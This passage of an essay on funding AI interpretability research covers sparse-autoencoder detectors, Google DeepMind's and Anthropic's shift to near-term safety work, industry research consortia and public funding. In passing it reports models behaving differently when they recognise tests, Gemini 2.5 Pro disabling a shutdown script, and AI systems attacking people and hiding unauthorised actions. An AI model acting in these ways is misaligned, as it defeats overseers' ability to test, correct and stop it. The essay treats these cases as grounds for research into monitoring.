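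The researchers compared two kinds of detector. The first, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal activity, and a high total means the request is probably harmful. The second used features found by a sparse autoencoder. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar requests better, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

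| Detector | Requests like those in training | Unfamiliar kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| One autoencoder feature | Poor | Poor |

Training the autoencoders on conversations, which were more like the task, closed only about half of the gap. The simpler method still performed better and used fewer resources, and the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

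Another problem is that the autoencoder's features miss a good deal of what makes a model capable. Researchers can measure this by replacing a model's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and seeing how well the model still works. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. OpenAI reported a tenfold loss for its GPT-4 autoencoder the same year.

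The method still has some value despite these results. Researchers have used it to discover things they were not looking for, including signs inside a model of whether it knows facts about a person or place. It also did better than simple probes at detecting personal data in text in several languages, although not in English text alone. Google DeepMind's researchers judged only that sparse autoencoders were not useful enough to justify the field's level of investment in them. Premise 5 depends on whether additional spending is worthwhile, and for this one method they judged that it was not.

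### Google DeepMind changes course

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose problems that they think must be solved for very capable AI to go well, and measure progress by results on practical tests. Nanda had already told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

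The new approach works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a goal that matters for future models, such as preventing a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test.
2. They find a "proxy task", something they can measure on a current model that would show progress towards the goal.
3. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.
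4. They develop a more complicated method only if the simple ones fail.

Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to decide within about two weeks whether a line of work is promising. Researchers should then look for a test that confirms what they think they have learned, and move on if they cannot find one.

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate had fallen to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Work on the model's internals had partly corrected a failure of outside testing, which is good evidence that some interpretability research is worth its cost. But the researchers had found the pattern by comparing a single pair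 of prompts, and years of work on sparse autoencoders had not produced a better one.

In another case, looking inside the model proved unnecessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Once they told the model that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Interpretability is valuable only for what it adds to the best substitute, and here it would have added almost nothing.

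The Google DeepMind team admits that the most important discoveries may come from undirected basic science and thinks some fraction of the field should continue doing it, though its members disagree about how much. But the team expects the field to do too much of it, because many researchers find such work the most appealing. This is the opposite of the usual worry that companies do too little basic research. Laboratories that let scientists choose their own projects, partly to recruit them for lower pay, could end up with more curiosity-driven research than is worthwhile.

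One reader commented on the post that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory of evolution in advance, least of all within ten years. Another critic argues in *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) that researchers who must beat outside methods that need few resources will keep whatever performs best, whether or not it helps them understand anything.

This is a real danger when understanding helps in many small ways. Suppose one project would raise the score on today's test by five points, while another would not change that score but would raise the scores on ten later tests by three points each. Judging both projects by today's test would mean choosing the wrong one. The team answers that a test can measure understanding too. For example, researchers can give a model a hidden goal and ask colleagues who do not know the goal to discover it. That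 helps when somebody can think of a suitable test in the time allowed, but it helps less with a theory whose uses nobody has yet imagined.

### Anthropic changes course

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026, two weeks after the company's shares began trading. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

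Lindsey first cites the needs of current safety work. Developers can catch many problems by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic's team therefore wants to improve and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity directly.

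The team also investigates why models misbehave. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Interpretability researchers are well placed to find out what led a model to act this way. Lindsey adds that alignment training often generalises poorly, so attempts to shape Claude's character may change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team wants to predict such failures.

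This last subject shows that Anthropic still does basic research alongside applied research. A general account of how training affects behaviour in new situations would be useful to every developer, and the team says it continues to study the basic science of how models think and generalise. By the OECD's criteria this is oriented basic research, like much of what the team did before. However, the team has moved away from one particular long-term project, breaking a model down completely into parts.

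General methods have also continued to appear under the team's name, including two in *Circuits Updates*. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) described a new kind of sparse autoencoder. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations, and released the code. Both projects came through the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports researchers for a limited period, so they are weaker evidence about what the permanent staff do.

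The change roughly fits Amodei's timetable. Work that produces results within 6 to 18 months of December 2026 would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028, close to the date he set for detecting most problems in a model. A team that takes that date seriously has little time for a project that might not finish until 2035.

Falling confidence in written reasoning also weakens one of Google DeepMind's 2025 arguments. If models stop writing down the thoughts that matter, reading their reasoning becomes a worse substitute for examining their internals, and interpretability becomes more valuable. Most of that added value may come from monitors rather than the older programme, since a monitor can work without anyone fully understanding the model.

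### Three explanations

Both changes have at least three possible explanations: companies faced commercial pressure, the older programme produced too little, or safety problems became too urgent to wait. Only commercial pressure directly supports the market-failure argument, although advocates of public funding could see both changes as proof that companies will not support slow research.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
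|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Teams favour work that wins customers or cuts costs, while researchers at universities and nonprofits carry on as before | Researchers with no customers make the same change |
| Poor results | Disappointing findings come before the change, and teams return to the older programme if its prospects improve | Teams ignore strong new results that they have been able to confirm |
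| Urgent safety needs | New work follows incidents and failing safeguards, even where it earns nothing, and long-term work recovers when the need eases | Teams stay with short projects after the urgent problems are under control |

Poor results best explain Google DeepMind's turn to nearer-term work. The negative findings came nine months before the announcement, and the team cut back the method that had done badly. The team says it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It also mentions new opportunities, since models now show signs of scheming and of recognising when they are being tested, which researchers could previously only imagine.

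The team addressed the commercial explanation in its own list of likely objections, saying that it did not need to prove itself useful to Google and had a lot of autonomy. Employees might say this whether or not it was true. More persuasive evidence against the commercial explanation is that Jacob Steinhardt, Stephen Casper and other researchers outside the AI companies had argued for a similar approach. The problems the team chose, such as hidden goals and resistance to shutdown, also have little to do with selling Gemini. Three weeks after the announcement, the team released *Gemma Scope 2*, another free set of interpretability tools, though it had presumably begun that work long before.

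Anthropic's case is harder to judge. Its team now studies the subjects we would expect under the safety explanation, and the incidents were real. Anthropic's *Alignment* lists an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents and a report of 9 October 2026 on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. A company that cared only about its share price would have had a reason not to publish such a report six weeks before its listing, although it would also have had to warn investors about serious risks.

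Lindsey describes a shift over the past year, so it probably began around the end of 2025. That is too early for either the listing or the attacks of summer 2026 to have started it, although preparations for the listing may have encouraged it and the attacks probably sped it up. By then, Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had only five members according to Google DeepMind, had already used interpretability to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. It is plausible that Anthropic expanded an approach that had worked on a small scale.

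Safety and commercial motives also overlap. When an AI model breaks into someone else's computers, its maker may lose customers and face lawsuits, so an investigation protects the company as well as the public. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire followed security breaches of this kind. An outsider trying to separate the two motives would have to look at problems that customers would never notice and that the company would never have to pay for. If the company's team works on those as seriously as on other problems, commercial pressure is a poor explanation for its work.

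The number of researchers on long-term projects before and after the change would show whether that work shrank or the new work simply outgrew it, but neither company publishes this. A company with plenty of money could meet an urgent need by hiring more people and leaving its long-term researchers where they were. If Anthropic's team moved people instead, then either suitable researchers are scarce, as premise 4 supposes, or the company thought the long-term work was worth less than the new work.

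Recent results at Goodfire test the second explanation. In 2023, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by their most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of a newer open model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons' responses have one main job and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as a single job. If he is broadly right, the older programme may have failed because its researchers chose the wrong tool, and its prospects are much better than they seemed in 2025.

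Outsiders cannot check whether this holds for the leading companies' own models. testingthewaters (2026) makes this complaint in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but expects at least some of the work to carry over. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which can check, confirm the results and return to studying whole networks, poor results were probably the main reason they stopped. If they confirm the results but do not return, commercial pressure or urgent safety work becomes a better explanation. Anthropic's update came only about two months after Cammarata's essay, too soon to count as a response.

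The turn to nearer-term work can leave society with too little long-term research even if companies made it for good reasons, because a general theory of neural networks would benefit outsiders more than monitors and investigations do. A laboratory that judges all this work by what it does for its own models will tend to undervalue the theory, even if everyone on the team cares more about safety than profit.

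The value of long-term research also depends on how many people are still doing it. In 2025, Google DeepMind recommended that any additional researcher choose practical work, when it believed most of the field preferred curiosity-driven science. Each researcher who takes that advice slightly weakens the case for the next one to follow it, because the best long-term projects lose the people who would have done them. Anthropic's team is moving in the same direction, so the advice may already need revising. Some of the abandoned questions still have private funding, because Goodfire has taken them up with its investors' money.

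## Joint research by competitors

AI companies could jointly fund long-term research that none of them would fund alone. Under Premise 6, no private arrangement makes up the shortfall, and a shared research programme is the most obvious one to test against that claim. In the earlier example, the six companies would together have gained $260 million from a $100 million project that none of them would fund. American chip makers faced a similar problem in the 1980s and set up a joint laboratory. AI companies have pooled much smaller sums so far and spent them mostly on testing models.

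### What counts as pre-competitive

In pre-competitive research, rival firms pool their work on shared problems before the stage at which their products compete. Each firm then uses the results in its own products. The boundary between the two stages is hard to draw for three kinds of AI research.

A shared benchmark is the easiest kind of joint research for competitors. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, uses 322 questions to test whether a model could help someone solve practical problems in virus research. The nonprofit SecureBio developed it with money from AI companies and foundations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Every developer needs such a test, and none of them sells one. Rivals would find it harder to agree on a benchmark of general ability, because customers use those scores to compare models.

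A shared tool for reading a model's internals is a less clear case of pre-competitive research. Each company can run the tool privately on its own model, so sharing it leaves their products distinct. But Goodfire sells such tools, so a free one would compete with its product. Whether research is pre-competitive therefore depends on which firms are in the group.

Companies would find it hardest to share methods that also improve products, like the feedback Goodfire gave its materials-design model, because the first company to have such a method could use it to win customers. Rivals might agree to share only the safety uses, but the same code would often serve both safety and product development.

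A rough test is whether a company would still want to pay for the result if all its rivals received it on the same day. It probably would for the virology benchmark and might for the tool, but it would have much less reason to pay for the method.

### When firms do more research together

Joint research doesn't always mean more research. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) shows why with a model of two firms that make the same product:

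1. Each firm starts with a cost of A per unit and chooses an amount of research, x, which lowers its own unit cost by x.
2. A share β of each firm's result reaches the other firm, whose unit cost falls by βx. If β is 0.8 and one firm cuts its cost by $10, the other saves $8 a unit.
3. The research costs γx²/2, so a cost cut twice as large is four times as expensive.
4. The firms then compete in the market. If they sell Q units in total, the price is a − bQ.

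Firms that choose their research separately each choose

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

while firms that choose it together, but still compete in the market, each choose

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

The two amounts are equal when β is one half. The table shows research per unit of a − A, with 4.5bγ set to 9.

| Share of each result that reaches the other firm (β) | Separate choice | Joint choice | Best for society |
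|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.37 |

The turning point is one half because a firm's research affects its rival in two ways. It helps the rival by lowering the rival's costs, but hurts it by making the firm a tougher competitor. Above one half, the benefit to the rival is larger than the harm, and firms deciding together do more research because they count that benefit. Below one half, the harm is larger, so they agree to do less research and take less business from each other.

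Research costs rise with the square of x, so the firms spend about three times as much together as separately when β is 0.8, and a little over a third as much when β is 0.2. Output rises by about 19% in the first case, which benefits buyers, and falls by about 10% in the second, which hurts them.

Even at 0.8, joint research falls far short of what would be best for society, because the firms ignore the gains to buyers. The size of the gap depends heavily on the chosen numbers, and part of the gap comes from assuming that society would also set output at the ideal level.

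In an erratum to the paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggest that pre-competitive research spills over more than specific, applied development. General interpretability methods seem to spill over easily, since rival laboratories took up sparse autoencoders within months. A monitor built for one company's product probably spills over little (a low β), and companies that coordinated their spending on such monitors might spend less than if each set its budget alone.

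The economists also point out that cooperation can raise β, up to 1 if the firms share everything. With the same numbers, two firms whose results would otherwise barely leak (β = 0.2) would raise their research from 0.26 to 0.40 if they chose the amount jointly and shared all their results. A joint laboratory whose members share results could therefore increase research even where an agreement on budgets alone would reduce it.

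This simple model assumes identical products and research that predictably lowers costs. Fundamental interpretability research is much less predictable, and some of its value lies in preventing harm to outsiders, which neither firm would take into account whether they decided separately or together.

### SEMATECH

SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") is the best-known test of joint research by American rivals. Fourteen US chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed it in 1987, when they were losing customers to Japanese producers. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid just under half.

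Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical employees at the laboratory in Austin, Texas.

SEMATECH worked on how to make chips and left chip design to its members. Its by-laws prohibited it from selling chips. One early priority was to shrink the lines etched on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns. To do this, SEMATECH bought manufacturing equipment, experimented with it and passed on what it learned. It later shifted towards giving grants to equipment makers. Three members left in 1992 and 1993 and complained about this change.

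Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared SEMATECH members with other American chip firms from 1970 to 1993. They estimated that membership lowered a firm's research spending by about 1.4% of its sales, or roughly $300 million a year for the members together. The estimate includes members' dues. The reduction is relative to non-members, whose research spending rose from 7.4% of sales before 1988 to 11.3% afterwards, while members' spending rose slightly, from 10.5% to 11.4%.

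The economists considered two readings:

- **Sharing.** Members stopped duplicating each other's work. If 14 firms would each have spent $10 million testing the same machine, a single joint test saves $130 million and teaches them just as much.
- **Commitment.** Members bound themselves to fund research that each would otherwise have left to the others. On this reading, total spending should rise.

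The fall in spending fits the first reading better. Irwin and Klenow concluded that firms had every private incentive to share research, so the government had no reason to subsidise the sharing. Only five of the 14 current and former members they surveyed replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang found serious problems with this study. The study had reported some results under the wrong headings, and they could not reproduce others from the same data. They added 46 firms and extended the period to 1998, but their own estimates were imprecise and changed with the method. The data still suggested that SEMATECH had reduced members' research somewhat.

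They also argued that a fall in spending does not show which reading is right. Firms that commit to joint research may still spend less in total if sharing saves enough. Sharing can also increase spending. Suppose two firms each need $60 million of preliminary research before spending $50 million on a product that will earn $100 million. Neither would go ahead alone, because the total cost would be $110 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million and makes a profit, so their combined research spending rises from zero to $160 million.

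The budget of a joint interpretability programme can be a poor measure of how much knowledge it produces. The laboratories that developed sparse autoencoders had to train separate ones for their different models, but they could have shared some of the work on the method. A joint programme might have cut their total spending without reducing what they learned.

Flamm and Wang put more weight on the fact that members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. This is good evidence that rivals can sustain existing joint research without a subsidy, but it doesn't show that they would have started it without one.

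SEMATECH is a weaker precedent for fundamental research. About 80% of its research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Companies that pool their money may still prefer quick results, as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams now do on their own.

### What AI companies do together

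In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that develops common safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined later. DIGIT reported that the forum planned at its launch to coordinate research in several areas, including mechanistic interpretability.

The Forum itself is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Most of the research money is in its AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies set up in late 2023 with three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

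| AI Safety Fund | Amount ($m) | Recipients | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, from 2024 | 4.0 | 12 | Biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour |
| Second round, November 2025 | 5.2 | 11 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content |
| Whole fund | 12 | | |

None of the second-round projects listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* appears from its title to be about interpretability. The closest is Apollo Research's work on "black box" monitors for scheming, which by definition do not use a model's internals. The Forum intends to spend the rest of the fund on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

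The fund's early rules also left little room for fundamental work. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, it would support only research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art models. This would have excluded the study of the small network that had learned clock arithmetic. Such a rule also favours tests of behaviour, because outside researchers can rarely see inside the leading companies' deployed models.

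If the Forum's six members each paid SEMATECH's maximum dues of $15 million, they would raise $90 million a year. Even without adjusting for inflation since 1987, that is more than seven times the whole AI Safety Fund, some of which came from philanthropists.

Researchers at rival companies work together on interpretability without a common budget, as they did on the review by Sharkey and colleagues. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and the nonprofits EleutherAI and Decode Research published *The Circuits Research Landscape*. They had reproduced and extended Anthropic's method for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Such collaboration lets researchers share methods and check results, but each organization still decides how many researchers to employ.

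Most of the companies' other joint work concerns testing and security. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common scale for rating jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A company can use the scale to decide which weaknesses to fix first. Such scales are useful and easy to share, but they do little to explain how models work.

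### Free riding and secrecy

A company can use a consortium's published results without joining. If the six companies in the earlier example split the $100 million cost equally, each would pay about $17 million. A company that left would save that money and still gain $40 million from the research.

However, free riding need not end the project. If three companies remained, each would pay about $33 million and still come out ahead. If one of those three also left, the other two would gain only $100 million together, just enough to cover the cost, and the project would probably end. Each of the three therefore has a reason to stay. Forming the group may be harder, since every company would rather be one of the three outside the group.

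Because there are only a handful of leading AI companies, they should be able to agree on joint research more easily than firms in an industry of hundreds. In the models that Flamm and Wang review, a joint laboratory produces the most useful research when members commit to agreed budgets, and the least when each member chooses its own contribution. SEMATECH kept its members from choosing their own contributions by charging fixed dues, and a mutual insurer could do something similar by collecting the money through premiums.

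SEMATECH also tried to make outsiders pay by withholding results from them. At first, equipment makers had to wait a year before selling non-members machines developed with its help, and members had exclusive use of its other knowledge for two years. Critics objected strongly, and SEMATECH relaxed these rules within a few years. An interpretability consortium could impose similar rules, but they would keep safety methods from developers outside it, including those with the fewest researchers of their own.

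Secrecy is a particular problem for interpretability. OpenAI could test Anthropic's models without learning how Anthropic built them, but to study their internals it would need access to some of Anthropic's most closely guarded information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that even the two companies' joint testing covered only models already available to the public.

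Companies could avoid much of this problem by studying open models together, or by developing shared tools that each would use in private. SEMATECH similarly improved the machines that all chip makers needed and left each member's designs alone. But findings from an open model may not hold for a larger, secret one. An outside specialist could also work inside several companies under confidentiality agreements, as Goodfire has begun to do at OpenAI, although its clients would decide much of what it could publish.

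### Competition law

Companies sometimes blame competition law for their limited cooperation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

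Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because it feared that the threat of lawsuits was discouraging joint research. As later amended, the act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research. It also limits damages for companies that notify the government of their venture. A successful plaintiff, who could normally collect three times its loss, can collect no more than its actual loss from these companies.

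The act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, the testing of models and the exchange of research findings, which describes most interpretability research. It doesn't cover agreements to restrict the sale of products or divide markets, or exchanges of information about prices and costs that the research does not reasonably require. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model supports this distinction. With β at 0.8, firms that cooperate on output as well as research do even more research (0.38), but they sell about 4% less than firms that don't cooperate at all.

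Felstead thinks that the act would probably protect joint work on safety tests and technical benchmarks, and that courts would uphold most safety research in any case. He worries more about legal uncertainty. The government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. Private plaintiffs can sue whatever the guidance says, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against a lawful project.

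The public argument over antitrust and AI mostly concerns the companies' request for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An agreement to delay products could well count as an illegal restriction on output, and the 1984 act probably would not protect it. A joint laboratory that studied how models work would not raise this problem, as long as its members stayed free to release products as they wished. The lawyer Evan Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

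Companies have cooperated despite legal doubts when each had a clear interest in doing so. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models' abilities, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). That work protects their revenue. Each company can expect to gain much less from a general theory of how networks store concepts, which is probably a bigger obstacle to funding it jointly than competition law.

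## Whether public or philanthropic money would do better

Even if companies neglect valuable research and will not fund it jointly, a government or foundation may not do better. An outside funder has to pick projects worth more than they cost, avoid replacing money companies would have spent anyway, and pay for whatever is holding the research back. A grant for an excellent project achieves little if a company was about to do the same work, or if the researcher can't get access to the model she needs to study.

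Economists call it crowding out when public money replaces private money. Suppose a government spends $100 million on interpretability and companies respond by cutting their own interpretability budgets by $30 million. Research spending rises by only $70 million, but the companies can spend the $30 million they save on something else. Suppose also that each dollar returns $1.50 when spent on interpretability and $1.10 when spent on the companies' alternative, and that each dollar of tax costs the economy $1.25. The programme then produces $138 million of value for $125 million. It would break even if companies cut their budgets by $62.5 million instead. Some crowding out is therefore tolerable, but how much depends on how valuable the research is.

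### Evidence on crowding out

The standard review is *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000), by Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole. Of 33 sets of results from the previous 35 years, 11 showed public money replacing private money on balance. The share was much higher in studies of individual firms or business units (9 of 19) than in studies of whole industries or countries (2 of 14).

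David and his co-authors considered the evidence inconclusive because few studies had a convincing comparison. Agencies tend to choose firms with good projects, and those firms might have raised their spending without a grant. Industry totals can mislead too, since a promising new technology may attract public and private money at the same time.

Later studies used better comparisons. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, used changes in defence budgets, which governments usually make for military reasons. It found that a 10% rise in government-funded R&D in an industry led to a rise of roughly 5% in privately funded R&D. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared small energy companies that narrowly won a US government grant with those that narrowly missed one. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance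 of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, apparently because it paid for a prototype. Later grants of about $1 million had little effect.

These results are encouraging for start-ups but less so for large AI companies, which don't need a grant to build a prototype. Raffaello Bronzini and Eleonora Iachini (2014) studied an Italian regional programme and found that small firms raised their investment by about as much as they received, while larger firms did not raise theirs.

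*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023), by Ashish Arora and colleagues, is the study most relevant to interpretability. It separates three things that universities produce: published knowledge, inventions and trained scientists. Published knowledge by itself had little effect on research at established companies. University inventions reduced that research, perhaps because start-ups used them to compete with those companies, while newly trained scientists increased it. If interpretability works the same way, a grant that trains ten researchers may do more for corporate research than one that produces ten papers. But the papers could still be valuable to other people, and it may be sensible for a company to stop doing what a university now does better.

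Public money can also raise salaries without producing much more research. Austan Goolsbee noted in 1998 that most R&D spending pays scientists and engineers, whose numbers grow slowly. He estimated that ignoring the effect on wages could make government research funding look 30% to 50% more effective than it was. This is a serious concern for interpretability, which has only hundreds of specialists. A foundation that hires 30 experienced researchers away from AI companies doesn't add 30 researchers to the field, but it may change what they work on. That could be worth paying for if they stop building one company's monitors and start developing theory that everyone can use.

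### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The US government has already run a large programme on a closely related subject, explainable AI. DARPA called for proposals in 2016, and the research ran from May 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" because it had human users in mind. A typical user would be an intelligence analyst deciding whether to act on an AI system's recommendation.

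The programme received $17.4 million in fiscal year 2018 and $18.8 million in 2019, and the agency requested $26.1 million for 2020, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019). The previous year's edition lists another $11.1 million for 2017. The total is about $73 million before any spending in 2021, or roughly $6 million for each of the 12 research teams if split equally. One team, led by Charles River Analytics with two universities and a cognitive engineering firm, had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million.

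Eleven of the twelve teams DARPA sponsored built systems that could explain themselves, and the twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA had planned to test the systems on the same problems in data analysis and autonomous vehicles, but it let the teams work on a wider range of problems. The US Naval Research Laboratory instead scored how well each team had designed its experiments. The change probably produced more varied research, but DARPA gave up a direct comparison of the methods, which a sponsor of many competing teams is unusually well placed to arrange.

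About 12,700 people took part in the teams' experiments. In one, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Andrew Anderson and colleagues asked 124 people to work out how an AI player made decisions in a simple strategy game. Participants saw a heat map of the player's attention, bars showing the rewards it predicted, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the player significantly better than those who saw neither.

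The programme's other results were mixed. Several teams found that training a system to explain itself could improve its performance, although DARPA had assumed that more explainable systems would be less accurate. Researchers at Berkeley found that people trusted a system more if it could also take their advice. The psychologists described how people understand explanations but could not build a computer model to predict which explanations would work. The teams also left a free collection of software and papers.

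Large language models soon made much of this work less relevant. Many of the teams used heat maps that showed which parts of an image had led a system to its answer. Heat maps suit a system that gives one label to one picture, but a chatbot's answer may involve hundreds of successive predictions, and highlighting words in the prompt does not reveal whether the model is trying to deceive the user. Heat maps had problems even with images. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same heat map.

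One part of the programme has stayed much more relevant. David Bau and colleagues at MIT studied the internal units of networks that generate images. They found, for example, that some units corresponded to trees, and switching these off removed the trees from the pictures. Mechanistic interpretability researchers now do similar work, and Bau went on to direct the National Deep Inference Fabric, a public research service for studying large models.

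It is hard to say how well DARPA chose, because the fairest comparison is with what AI companies would have done with the same $73 million, and nobody knows that. DARPA backed a subject that became important, years before most people had heard of it, but concentrated on the users of fairly small systems. When the programme ended, a year before ChatGPT was released, its managers considered catastrophic AI a remote concern. AI companies at the time did not foresee everything that followed either.

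The case that DARPA added to private research is stronger. Dave Gunning, who managed the programme until 2019, said in TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) that others were already building tools for AI developers, so he was glad DARPA had not focused on them. By the same reasoning, a new public programme should probably avoid funding the monitors that companies already build for their own models. But a funder that avoids what companies do can end up supporting work that turns out to matter less, as partly happened with DARPA's focus on end users.

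### What governments and foundations fund now

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness, run with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, but did not specify a budget. AI Forge, DARPA's joint programme with the NSF, largely fits that description. The NSF had already awarded $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric in May 2024.

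Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a group of public bodies, foundations and companies that included Anthropic and Amazon. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, and the first round of grants supported 60 projects. The project is a partial exception to premise 6, because rival companies are paying into a fund that a government body runs. Crowding out is also harder to judge, because a company could give to the fund and spend less on its own researchers.

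A larger British investment shows that public money for fundamental AI research does not necessarily fund interpretability. In June 2026 UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, announced up to £60 million for two university laboratories. The money covers six years, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026), and the laboratories also get large-scale computing, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*. Their research will be on new designs for AI and new ways for it to learn, not on interpretability. If they succeed, interpretability researchers may have to adapt their methods to unfamiliar kinds of model.

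UKRI initially committed only about £8 million to each laboratory and made the rest depend on an assessment in autumn 2026. This protects the public from paying for a failure, but fundamental research rarely has much to show after a few months. A government can therefore be impatient too, although UKRI presented the assessment as a check on early progress and plans rather than on results. The laboratories are part of a four-year, £1.6 billion plan for AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *School of Informatics researchers part of new research lab* (2026), so interpretability must compete for money with many other public aims.

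Among philanthropists, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in February 2025 for about $40 million of technical safety research in 21 areas, some of them in interpretability. Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for AI safety science the same month. Its *AI Interpretability* describes a programme for academics and nonprofits that includes a competition to detect deception by language models. One set of teams prepares the deceptive behaviour, and the other has to find it without knowing in advance what it is.

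This competition could provide evidence on premise 5. If the teams that look inside the models do no better than teams that only read the output, a funder should hesitate before spending more. An outside funder also has less to lose than a company from publishing disappointing results, although Google DeepMind did publish its own on sparse autoencoders.

| Programme | Amount | Announced | What it covers |
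|---|---|---|---|
| National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million | May 2024 | Tools and computing for interpretability |
| Open Philanthropy's call | About $40 million | February 2025 | Technical AI safety |
| Schmidt Sciences' safety science grants | $10 million | February 2025 | Technical AI safety |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | July 2025 to February 2026 | Alignment |
| UKRI's two laboratories | Up to £60 million | June 2026 | New kinds of AI |

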